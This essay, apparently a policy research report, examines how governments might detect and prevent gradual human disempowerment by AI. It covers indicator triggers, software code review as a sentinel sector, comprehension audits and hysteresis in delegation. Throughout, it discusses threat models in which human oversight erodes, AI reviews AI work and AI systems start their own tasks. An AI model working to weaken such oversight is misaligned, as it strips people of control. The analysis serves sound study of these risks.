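Sometimes a warning does not change the decision. With the middle trigger level, the event occurs in four of the 886 years without a warning, or about 0.45%. If the response costs less than 0.45% of the loss it would avoid, the government should act whether or not there is a warning. Du Plessis and colleagues make the same point about an action that costs nothing. The middle trigger level is useful only when the response costs between 0.45% and 14% of the loss avoided. Anyone who regards permanent disempowerment as an almost unlimited loss may therefore conclude that cheap protections should not wait for a trigger.

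These results depend heavily on the 2% yearly chance. For the same indicator, fewer than 2% of warnings would be right if the chance were 0.2%, and 47% would be right if it were 10%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this chance for gradual disempowerment, and there are no past cases for calculating how often an indicator would detect it. Analysts would have to rely on models or on other kinds of institutional decline, so their first trigger levels would be little better than informed guesses.

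### Designing the rule

Two indicators can work better than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose each detects 80% of events and gives false alarms in 10% of quiet years, and their errors are unrelated. The yearly chance of the event is again 2%. If the government acts only when both give a warning, false alarms fall to 1% of quiet years and 57% of warnings are right, but detection falls to 64%. If it acts when either gives a warning, detection rises to 96%, but false alarms rise to 19% and only 9% of warnings are right. Real indicators would probably share some errors, since a recession can disturb several economic measures at once, so a second indicator would help less than in this example.

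A second measure can also make a rule harder to evade. In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Representative Greg Casar, who sponsored the AI tax bill, said the bill taxes the higher of two values so that companies cannot lower their tax by redefining a token.

An index that combines many measures into one score can hide a loss in one part behind a gain in another. If household incomes rose while citizens lost influence over legislation, the score might not move. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding* presents an early pilot of such an index, which rates countries' vulnerability along five pathways, including economic inequality. A government using such an index would do better to set a trigger level for each part. Du Plessis and colleagues expect that decision-makers with different time scales will typically need a dashboard of warnings. For example, an education ministry that needs ten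 years to train new teachers should set a lower trigger level than a tax authority that can change a rate within months.

Designers must also decide whether a trigger should be automatic or advisory. An automatic trigger starts the response without another decision, so it is faster and gives lobbyists less opportunity to intervene, although a legislature can still suspend the rule. An advisory trigger only obliges officials to consider acting. This lets them check whether the figure has moved for some unrelated reason, but it also lets them delay and make excuses again. Automatic triggers seem best suited to responses that are easy to reverse, such as longer unemployment benefits.

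When a response grows with the indicator, a slightly mistaken reading leads to only a slightly mistaken response. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* warns that overreacting to fears of job losses could waste resources and that underpreparing could leave workers without support. It favours labour policies that governments can scale to AI's measured effects. The AI tax works this way. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a press release from Casar's office, the computer scientist Serena Booth argues that the tax would raise little revenue if predictions of mass job losses proved wrong, so a mistake would cost little.

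### Three conditions for a good decision

Du Plessis and colleagues list three conditions for judging how to respond to a warning. Decision-makers must have some knowledge of the possible futures, know what actions are available, and be able to estimate the costs and benefits of acting and not acting with some confidence. All three are more likely to hold for the near future.

Of these conditions, gradual disempowerment comes closest to meeting the one about actions. Governments can tax AI companies, support workers, require human oversight or restrict what AI systems may decide, but it is less clear how well these measures would work. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the incentive to get around a limit grows with the value it sacrifices. They also think countries would need to coordinate, since those that accepted limits could fall behind economically.

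Researchers have described how people might lose influence over the economy, the state and culture, but not how fast this would happen or which losses would come first. A trigger level set for the next two or three years is therefore easier to defend than one meant to last for decades.

The condition about costs and benefits is the hardest to meet. Analysts can estimate what some responses would cost. Bourne, for example, puts monthly payments of $1,000 to every American at $3.7 trillion a year. But nobody has a credible figure for the value of keeping human influence, and Du Plessis and colleagues point out that costs and benefits often differ between groups. A limit on delegation might reduce an AI company's revenue while protecting a worker's job. Job losses are easier to value, because economists can estimate lost wages and the cost of retraining. Governments can therefore justify a trigger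 level for unemployment much more easily than one for human influence as a whole, even though unemployment may barely change while that influence disappears.

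## The case for watching the sectors that automate first

Nobody can yet measure human influence across a whole economy, but analysts may be able to measure it well in a few sectors. If those sectors adopt AI early, they might show what is coming while others still have time to respond. Epidemiologists have long used a similar method, called sentinel surveillance.

### What makes a good sentinel

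Because a health agency cannot test everyone who has a cough, it can ask a few clinics to report each week how many patients have flu-like symptoms and to send some swabs to a laboratory. These clinics see only a small fraction of all cases, but they count in the same way every week, so a rise in their figures usually means that flu is spreading in the wider population.

A sentinel sector would give early warning of delegation to AI, as sentinel clinics do for flu. It has to automate before other sectors, or it gives no lead time. It also needs good records, kept the same way for years. And analysts have to know how changes in that sector relate to changes in others. Flu clinics meet this last condition because the same virus infects people everywhere and agencies can check the clinics' figures against past seasons. There are no past waves of delegation to AI to check against, so any inference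 from a software company to a hospital is largely a guess.

### Reading lead time from adoption curves

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The logistic curve is a simple description of this pattern:

**p = 1/(1 + exp(−r(t − m)))**

Here p is the share of adopters at time t, m is the date when the share reaches 50%, and r is the growth rate. The same equation can be rearranged into a straight line:

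**ln(p/(1 − p)) = r(t − m)**

The left side is 0 at 50% adoption and about −2.2 at 10%, and it rises by r every year. If r is 0.8, an economy at 10% therefore needs about 2.7 years to reach the 50% that a sentinel sector has already reached.

Adoption may grow faster in the economy than it did in the sector, since later adopters can buy tools that others have already tested and made cheaper. If the economy's growth rate is 1.6, it reaches 50% adoption in 1.4 years. The economy also continues to catch up with the sector, so the sector's lead is even shorter at higher levels of adoption.

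| Level of adoption | Sector's lead if the economy grows at 0.8 a year | Sector's lead if the economy grows at 1.6 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 80% | 2.7 years | 6 months |
| 90% | 2.7 years | None |

A problem that appears late in the sector's adoption may therefore give almost no warning. If human oversight started to fail only at 80% adoption, a fast-following economy would reach that level six months later. Even 2.7 years (about 32 months) is well short of the 54 months the government needed in the earlier invented example.

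These calculations assume that everyone eventually adopts. Adoption might instead level off at 40%, and the early part of the curve would look much the same.

### How far software has got

Software development is the obvious sector to watch for early warning. Programmers had useful AI tools early, and their work leaves dated records of who changed what and who approved it. But estimates of how much of the work AI does vary enormously.

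AI companies report some of the highest figures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. These companies sell AI tools, so they have an interest in reporting high numbers.

Other estimates come from researchers outside the companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the internal records of one business software company, which labels its AI-written pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies AI-generated functions in the programming language Python. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched projects on GitHub, a site where developers share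 code, for traces of coding agents, which can write a whole pull request from a description of the task. Bodkin and colleagues looked for similar traces in open-source AI projects.

| Measure | AI's share | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests at one software company, April 2026 | About 90% | Company's own labels, analysed by He and colleagues |
| New code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 75% or more | Self-reported |
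| Python functions written in the US | 29% | Classifier |
| GitHub projects with signs of coding agents, February 2026 | 22% to 29% | Traces in the code |
| Pull requests in open-source AI projects, mid-2026 | At least 17% | Traces in the code |

On a logistic curve with a growth rate of 0.8 a year, moving from 17% to 90% takes almost five years, so the choice of measure could matter more than the lead time. Following one measure over time is safer than comparing several. For example, an earlier version of *Agentic Much?* put coding-agent adoption at 16% to 23%, so adoption has risen on that measure, whatever its true level.

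The rest of the economy started much lower. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* cites a Census Bureau survey in which 3.7% of US firms reported using AI in September 2023. The Bureau changed its question in November 2025 (*AI and the Two Margins of Work*, 2026), so analysts cannot simply extend that series to the present. A share of firms is also hard to compare with a share of code, because a firm where one employee uses AI counts the same as a firm that has automated half its work.

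Anthropic publishes another self-reported figure that comes closer to measuring human influence. Bodkin and colleagues report that in August 2026 the company's AI model, Claude, "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Claude is at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. They point out that a person can approve work under this definition of "leads" without understanding it.

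### What happened to human review

He and colleagues give the most detailed account of what such a change does inside a company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer rose 2.09-fold. The researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same months, and attributed an increase of about 1.46-fold to AI. They are less sure of the exact size of this effect because developers chose when to start using the tools.

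Pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company coped mainly by automating review.

| Share of pull requests | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| With an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

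Meanwhile, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. That could mean the AI reviewers were doing a good job, though He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and long-term maintenance problems. A manager who watched only output and reversals would have seen success and missed the change in who was checking the code. A gradual loss of influence would probably look like this from inside an institution. The company could still reverse it by slowing down and bringing back human review.

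The open-source projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied show a similar but less clear-cut decline. Their data cover 224 organisations and compare early 2024, before coding agents were common, with late 2025 and the first half of 2026. Human reviewers still looked at about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, but they left fewer comments. By June 2026, the number of comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others. Accounts that submit changes in bulk, usually with automation tools, received the least attention. Fewer comments might partly reflect better code, so Bodkin and colleagues treat the decline as suggestive.

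Reviewers are also delegating some of their thinking. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and between 13% and 23% had AI generate review comments autonomously. But 89% said they checked whether AI comments on the changes they were reviewing were valid.

People may nevertheless keep more influence over the finished product than these figures suggest. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. Coding activity rose by 40% with autocomplete tools, 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and 180% with autonomous agents. But the 180% rise led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan, and app downloads did not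 rise to match.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so more AI effort is a poor replacement for the human effort a release still needs. A bottleneck slows a company down, but it also protects human influence, because the work cannot get past that step without people. The company that He and colleagues studied had such a bottleneck in code review and removed much of it within a year.

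### Customer service and question-and-answer sites

A sentinel should also show whether people can take work back. Customer service is useful here because companies can, in principle, rehire agents if customers complain. The evidence so far is mixed. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, cite research in which AI helped customer service agents by giving them background information on each problem. But payroll data charted by SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, show employment falling among young customer service representatives and roughly stable or growing among older ones. Rehiring after automation would be good evidence that delegation in this sector was still reversible.

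Question-and-answer sites may find it harder to recover than companies, because a company can advertise for new staff but a site that depends on volunteers has to persuade them to return. With fewer experts, the site has fewer new answers, which gives people even less reason to visit. Acemoglu and colleagues report that activity has fallen on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and that the evidence strongly suggests people are asking AI systems instead. People also read and write less on Wikipedia in the areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a similar loss of shared knowledge can become permanent, even though each person's choice to rely on AI is reasonable.

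### A signal in employment

The best-known attempt to use a sentinel for AI is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which looks at young workers using payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. The title refers to the canaries that miners carried because poisonous gas affected the birds before it affected people.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in data up to July 2025. Companies were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap,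 and there was no sign of widespread job losses.

This looks like an early warning that the total would barely show, because the affected group is small, but AI may not be the cause. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) suspect remote work, which makes junior staff harder to supervise and train. They used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. Occupations suited to remote work are largely the ones exposed to AI, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean identical rankings). Examined separately, each factor predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When Lambert and Schindler examined both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero.

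The timing also counts against AI as the sole cause. Harvard economist David Deming notes in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. A New York Fed analysis described in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) linked rising unemployment among young graduates to remote work and found that AI did not explain it. Temple University economist Joshua Mask (2026) found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen among young people with and without degrees, although AI affects graduates' occupations more.

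Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer some of these objections. When they controlled for remote work in their own data, the decline in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, shrank only from about 18% to 15%. They also found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree. Part of the decline reversed a pandemic boom, but that boom had unwound by late 2022, and the gap kept widening for more than three years afterwards.

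Other checks leave more doubt. Controlling for education cut the decline roughly in half. The payroll data also overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, they showed a gap of about 13 percentage points between the most and least exposed occupations, while a national survey showed a gap of about 2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. For now, their signal warrants investigation but is too uncertain to use as an automatic trigger.

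Remote work and AI may be compatible explanations. Deming suggests that remote work broke junior jobs into routine digital tasks that AI could later take over. If *AI and the Two Margins of Work* is right that job losses show up before job creation, employment figures from the first sectors to automate will tend to look worse than the eventual outcome.

### Would other sectors follow?

Software may be a poor guide to the rest of the economy. Developers can often test a program in seconds and undo a bad change the same day, but a company that buys a translation into a language none of its staff can read may not discover a mistake until a customer complains. Almost all of a programmer's work is already digital, and programmers rarely need a licence, whereas doctors and pilots do. AI companies also employ many programmers, so they have a strong reason to automate programming first.

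Even within software, results from one setting do not transfer easily to another. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers who adopted AI produced about 44% more pull requests in repositories started since 2022, but only about 12% more in older ones, a rise that could have been due to chance. If AI helps so much less with old code in the same company, its progress in software is weak evidence of how soon it will change a court or a tax office.

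Defenders of sentinels can reply that a sentinel does not have to be typical. A clinic near an airport may detect a new strain first because its patients are unusual. Defenders can also argue, less convincingly, that if human oversight weakens in software, where checking is easy, it will probably weaken in sectors where checking is hard. Developers may have relaxed their reviews because tests catch many mistakes and bad changes are easy to undo. Surgeons and judges have neither safeguard, so they might stay more careful.

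Watching human review in several sectors would help to settle whether software can serve as an early warning for the rest. If review declined in software and customer service but not in medicine and law, licensing or the seriousness of mistakes might be protecting it. If it declined in every sector, in the order they adopted AI, the case for using software as an early warning would be much stronger.

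Employment figures have the same weakness here as in the unemployment triggers, because a sector can lose jobs without people losing control of it. A supermarket that installs self-service tills may need fewer cashiers, while its managers keep as much say as before. Still, employment figures may be of some help in predicting future control. Lambert and Schindler warn that a lasting fall in junior hiring "hollows out the pipeline of future experienced workers". A sector that stops training beginners may later lack people who can tell when an AI system is wrong.

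### Measuring control directly

A sentinel sector would be more useful if its records showed what people can still decide. Software companies already log every review, so they could report how often human reviewers override AI-written work. They could check that figure by planting errors and seeing whether reviewers catch them.

They could also measure whether staff can work without the tool, since some experiments suggest that relying on AI can weaken this skill. An outage lets managers compare how much work teams complete with and without AI. Bodkin and colleagues propose a more systematic test for AI laboratories, called a comprehension audit. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, call a meeting at short notice and ask the people responsible to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. If nobody can explain an important part, the laboratory has to pause any release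 that depends on it. A team that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything.

A small sample can reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance. But no laboratory has tested the method, and staff might learn to pass the audit meeting without understanding much more of their work. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on automation, but Bodkin and colleagues found that neither company had proposed levels at which it would impose limits.

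Who sets the goals may matter most. A developer who asks an AI system to fix a particular fault has delegated the work but still decides what needs doing. That changes if AI systems also choose the tasks. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has described a series of steps in AI adoption. At step 3, people intervene only when something goes wrong. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself. Cherny puts Anthropic at step 3 and "pushing toward 4". Companies could track this move by recording whether a person or an AI system started each task, and whether anyone had the authority and time to cancel it.

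## The case against relying on warnings

Every method described so far assumes that a warning would come in time and that somebody would act on it. Some critics accept that people could gradually lose their influence but would not rely on a warning to prevent it. Others doubt that society is steadily heading that way, because they expect people to notice and push back.

### Why a warning might fail

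Sensible decisions to delegate can add up to a serious loss. Suppose 20 hospitals are each considering an AI system that reads X-rays. The first hospital takes little risk, because if the system fails it can borrow radiologists from the other 19. The tenth can still borrow from ten others. Once all 20 have delegated, no hospital has radiologists to lend, and none was responsible for the number of radiologists in the region.

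Skills may start to disappear before anyone adopts AI to replace them. When people expect AI to take over a kind of work, companies spend less on training for it and fewer people choose it as a career, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more attractive.

Employment figures are a poor warning signal because people can keep their jobs while AI takes over tasks within them. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about AI in robots and other machines, argues that this makes the disruption harder to see than in earlier automation, which replaced whole jobs or stages of production.

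Arms inspectors have had an easier task than anyone trying to foresee the harm an AI system will do, because nobody has a test for that harm comparable to the ones inspectors have used on weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes two Russian missiles that looked identical from the outside. A treaty banned only one of them, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons.

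Even an accurate warning needs a capable institution to respond to it, and governments may be automating those institutions too. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Officials who review AI decisions may need more AI to do it. If similar systems draft the rules and check the results, they could make the same mistake at both stages.

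Some responses could weaken people's position further. Suppose AI replaces most paid work and a government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. People would then depend on the government for money, and the government would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state.

However, an institution that has automated its routine work may still be able to respond. Chin and colleagues point out that losing control at a lower level does not necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. A tax office that can no longer process returns by hand might still be able to replace its software supplier.

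### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why people so often respond to a technology's harms too late. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become slow and expensive.

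Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, changing how people designed and used cars would have been easy, but nobody could predict the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Today people know about these harms but find them hard to remedy because so many other things depend on cars.

Early on, there is plenty of time to act but little to detect. As disempowerment becomes easier to detect, acting takes longer and less time remains. A warning system can therefore help only if, at some point in between, the evidence is good enough and change is still easy enough.

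Croy thinks such periods are common, because predictions improve gradually. By 1990, for example, people could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast the effects of petrol cars. With AI, the period may be short. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes a "pacing problem", in which legal institutions cannot keep up with technological change, and cites research that found many risks of generative AI became apparent only after it was widely deployed.

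*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests escaping the dilemma by keeping regulation flexible or by studying possible futures as early as possible. Flexible regulation still needs evidence to adapt to, and Collingridge did not believe anyone could reliably predict a new technology's effects.

Collingridge preferred decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. In Croy's account, a decision is corrigible if a mistake does little damage and people can discover it and undo the damage quickly and cheaply. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) list his related advice, which includes keeping options open, making technology less sensitive to error and managing how entrenched it becomes. They add that many small units leave more options than a few large ones that rely on specialised infrastructure. By that reasoning, a health service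 that can drop any one of five AI suppliers is safer than one that depends on a single system.

### Acting without a warning

A standing safeguard is a protection that applies from the start, whatever the indicators show. A fire door, for example, holds back smoke even if nobody hears the alarm.

One such safeguard is to reserve some decisions for people. A court could use AI to search past cases but allow only a judge to pass sentence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI autonomy in particular areas and restrict what AI systems may own.

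Employers could also require staff to practise without AI. Radiologists, for instance, might read X-rays unaided one day in every ten. Researchers have had to use models to estimate how much compulsory practice would help.

The remaining task is to keep the ability to reverse course. An agency could insist on contracts it can leave and records that people can read, and keep enough trained staff to restart the work. These preparations would also make a later warning more useful. In the earlier example with three years left, a response agreed in advance still came six months late. If trained staff cut the action stage from 24 months to six, the same response would come 12 months early.

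### What the safeguards cost

Collingridge admitted that keeping technology easy to correct is usually expensive. Croy objects that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without estimating how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. Knowing that some mistakes will happen is not enough, because they might be trivial. So the case for keeping technology easy to correct depends on some of the prediction that Collingridge had ruled out.

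Suppose a tax authority could spend $20 million a year on staff who can work without AI, and they would save $1 billion if its AI system failed. The staff are worth their cost if the chance of such a failure is above 2% a year. An official who puts the chance at 5% would keep them and one who puts it at 0.5% would not, but both may have little evidence for their estimates.

Croy's solution is to make sure at least some of the options under development are easy to correct. In the X-ray example, two of the 20 hospitals could keep working without AI and train radiologists for the rest. This would cost roughly a tenth as much as protecting all 20, but two hospitals could not take over the whole region's work at short notice.

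Safeguards need political support too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts the ability to build such support as part of the capacity to control a risk. Voters may refuse to pay for slower services to prevent a loss that nobody has yet demonstrated. Companies may also evade a safeguard, so somebody still has to measure whether people are really making the decisions reserved for them.

A safeguard can also preserve bad decisions. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to AI systems that reliably served human interests could be a grave mistake. This is a good reason to reserve few decisions for humans, but a weaker reason to let human skills disappear, because people may need those skills to check whether a system is reliable.

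The argument for acting without a warning is therefore strongest for measures that have few downsides and keep people able to change course. A broad ban on delegation would need much better evidence.

### Would society really slide?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh treat people as largely passive while technology carries society towards disaster. Both scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse, but not feedback that slows or reverses it.

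Jedlička expects people to respond to what they believe AI will do, as well as to what it has done. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A widely believed forecast of disempowerment might have the opposite effect, by provoking people into preventing it.

This is the basis of what he calls a social singularity. A technological singularity is a supposed threshold in AI development beyond which change would be extremely rapid. A social singularity is an upheaval that people cause because they expect that threshold, and it changes how they develop, use or govern AI. It could happen even if AI never reached the threshold.

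Organised resistance is one way this could begin. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to oppose them, which could lead to a conflict between two large groups.

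Countries may also follow different paths. Jedlička thinks the European Union's social protections could soften the effects of job losses, while China's government can control deployment more tightly. These differences matter for whether a loss is permanent, because countries that kept their human institutions strong might provide outside help that would be missing if all countries declined together.

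If Jedlička is right, extrapolating a trend in delegation could mislead, because a strike or an election might reverse it. But he doesn't estimate how likely that is, and says his framework is not a complete predictive model. His examples also give limited reassurance. He describes the direct impact of the Luddites and the Swing Riots as often short-lived, and present protests as too small to halt the spread of AI. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out.

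### The economic and political doubt

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives an economic reason to doubt that everyone would lose influence. Even if human labour became worthless, some people would still own companies, land and other capital, and AI systems could invest on their behalf. If AI systems earned wages, competition between them might push those wages down to the cost of running them. If it did not, governments could tax the wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

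The political argument is that the fairly small number of people who lead the main countries and AI companies would have strong reasons not to lose control, and truthful AI advisers could warn them. Because these leaders would deal with each other repeatedly, they could reward cooperation and punish anyone who broke an agreement. The essay puts the disempowerment of all humans, with AI reliably under control, at about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that did not share human goals.

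It also suggests leaving much of the work until later, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and they could use more powerful AI to solve it. The author calls these notes "very rough" and found the opposing case more convincing than expected after trying to construct it.

This argument bears more on who would lose influence than on whether people would lose it. If a few thousand owners and officials kept control, almost everyone would be disempowered even though humanity as a whole would not be. The essay acknowledges that power could become this concentrated. A warning system would therefore have to track how influence is distributed, as Moon and Boudreaux propose.

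### Could people still resist?

In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reader who appears to have co-written *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that owning something is not the same as controlling it. Property and taxes depend on a state to enforce the rules. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs for the king from about the 13th century. The king once had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. Today he has almost no say, though the authority still collects taxes in his name.

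David Duvenaud, another co-author, gave a similar example in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth.

Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters defeated and executed Charles I, and James II was overthrown. Later kings had seen where resistance could lead, and gave up their remaining powers more peacefully. If people lost power to AI in the same way, early conflicts would be an obvious warning to everyone else.

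Whether resistance would succeed depends partly on how much a company or government still needs the people resisting. Suppose a strike that stops all work costs a company $10 million a day. If AI systems can do 90% of the work, the same strike costs it only about $1 million a day. Protesters would also lose leverage over a government if AI systems replaced its soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance might allow a government to predict unrest and stop it early.

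Jedlička partly concedes this point. He warns against survivorship bias, here assuming that societies will always correct themselves because those that survived did so. He also says that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Resistance therefore seems most likely to work early, while employers and governments still depend on people. A clear warning might help resistance start in time, so his objection is partly a reason to have warnings.

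### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about whether a point of no return exists, whether analysts can tell a real signal from noise, and whether anyone would act on a real signal. The table separates the two kinds of critic because they answer these questions differently.

| View | Point of no return | Signal and noise | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical warnings | Needs a tipping point that society approaches slowly | Needs long, frequent records | Needs a quick response |
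| Preset trigger levels | Useful with or without one | Needs a sound measure of influence | Depends less on a late decision |
| Sentinel sectors | Useful with or without one | Needs other sectors to follow | Needs people elsewhere to respond |
| Standing safeguards | Most valuable if one exists | Needs no signal to start | Needs support before the evidence is clear |
| Doubts about the slide | Expects people to change course before one | Expects serious harm to be visible | Expects people to resist or coordinate |

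The advice to deal with problems as they emerge is much easier to defend if there is no point of no return, because waiting may do harm but would not rule out recovery. If there is such a point, the advice is safe only if the problems become visible early enough to act before it.

Analysts also have to distinguish a real loss of influence from a recession, a change in a survey question or a passing fashion for a new tool. If that took several years, trigger levels and sentinel sectors would be much less useful. Standing safeguards would then be more attractive, though their supporters would have less evidence to offer voters.

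An accurate warning is no use if those in charge ignore it, as NASA's managers did before the loss of *Challenger*. If officials usually ignore warnings, a government would do better to make responses automatic or put safeguards in place beforehand. If they usually act, advisory warnings may be enough, and people could delegate more to AI until a warning comes.

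## Is there a point of no return in delegation to AI?

Taking a task back from an AI system can be much harder than handing it over, and may get harder the longer people go without doing the task.

### Handing over and taking back

Suppose a ministry employs translators for $10 million a year and could buy AI translation instead. Switching to AI would cost $5 million once, for redundancy pay and software. Switching back would cost $25 million, because the ministry would have to recruit and train a new department. Spread over five years, that is $1 million and $5 million a year. The ministry therefore switches to AI when AI translation costs less than $9 million a year, but returns to translators only when it costs more than $15 million.

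The cost ratio in the table is the cost of people divided by the cost of AI. The ministry gives the work to AI when the ratio rises above 1.11 and returns it to people when the ratio falls below 0.67.

| Yearly price of AI | Cost ratio | If people do the work now | If AI does the work now |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | 1.25 | Switches to AI | Keeps AI |
| $12 million | 0.83 | Keeps people | Keeps AI |
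| $16 million | 0.63 | Keeps people | Switches to people |

When AI costs $12 million, the ministry keeps whichever arrangement it already has. If the price of AI fell to $8 million for a while and then returned to $12 million, the ministry would end up with AI even though translators were cheaper again. This is hysteresis, as in the lake that stays murky after the phosphorus input has fallen.

The gap can widen with time. If few translators were still in practice after ten years and rebuilding the department cost $75 million, the ministry would return to human translators only if AI cost more than $25 million a year, a ratio of 0.4. A high enough AI price would still bring them back, so this is not a point of no return. Delegation would reach that point only if people could not bear the cost of reversing it, or if nobody who wanted the work back had the power to order it.

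### Why the return costs more

Lost skill is the most obvious reason delegation to AI could be hard to reverse. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models a severe version, in which people whose capacity has fallen below a threshold keep losing it even after they stop using AI. In the model, they recover only with direct help, such as retraining, apprenticeships or time set aside to practice without AI.

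To rebuild a translation department, a ministry would need enough good translators, people who know which texts are politically sensitive, and managers who can judge the work. *AI Debris* (2026) describes a shortage of skilled staff, a loss of unwritten knowledge and weaker confidence in human judgment as "capability debris". The paper warns that organisations often expect the lost capabilities to return by themselves when they remove an AI system.

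The ministry cannot recover the $5 million it spent on the switch, so that expense is no longer a reason against using AI. Removing the software would also disrupt any other departments that have since built their services around it.

Competition can keep companies from taking work back from AI, just as it pushed them to delegate it. An industry-wide rule would remove that pressure, but it would not restore lost skills.

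Law can keep delegation in place through long contracts, or through liability rules that make it risky for a doctor to overrule an AI system. A legislature could change such rules fairly quickly if it wanted to.

When people lose bargaining power, their strikes and protests weaken. The loss also affects who can order work to be taken back from AI. In RAND's end state, where a single coalition decides everything, people outside the coalition could not take work back even if doing so were easy.

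### A model with two outcomes

*The enrichment paradox*, by Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han, models how lost skill and growing delegation could reinforce each other. In the model, H is human capability on a scale from 0 to 1, K is AI capability on the same scale, and D is the share of tasks people delegate to AI.

**dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD**

**dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)**

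In the first equation, people learn by doing the tasks they have not delegated. They learn slowly when they know almost nothing or are close to mastery. They forget faster the more they delegate. Setting ε to 0.01 lets them start learning again from zero.

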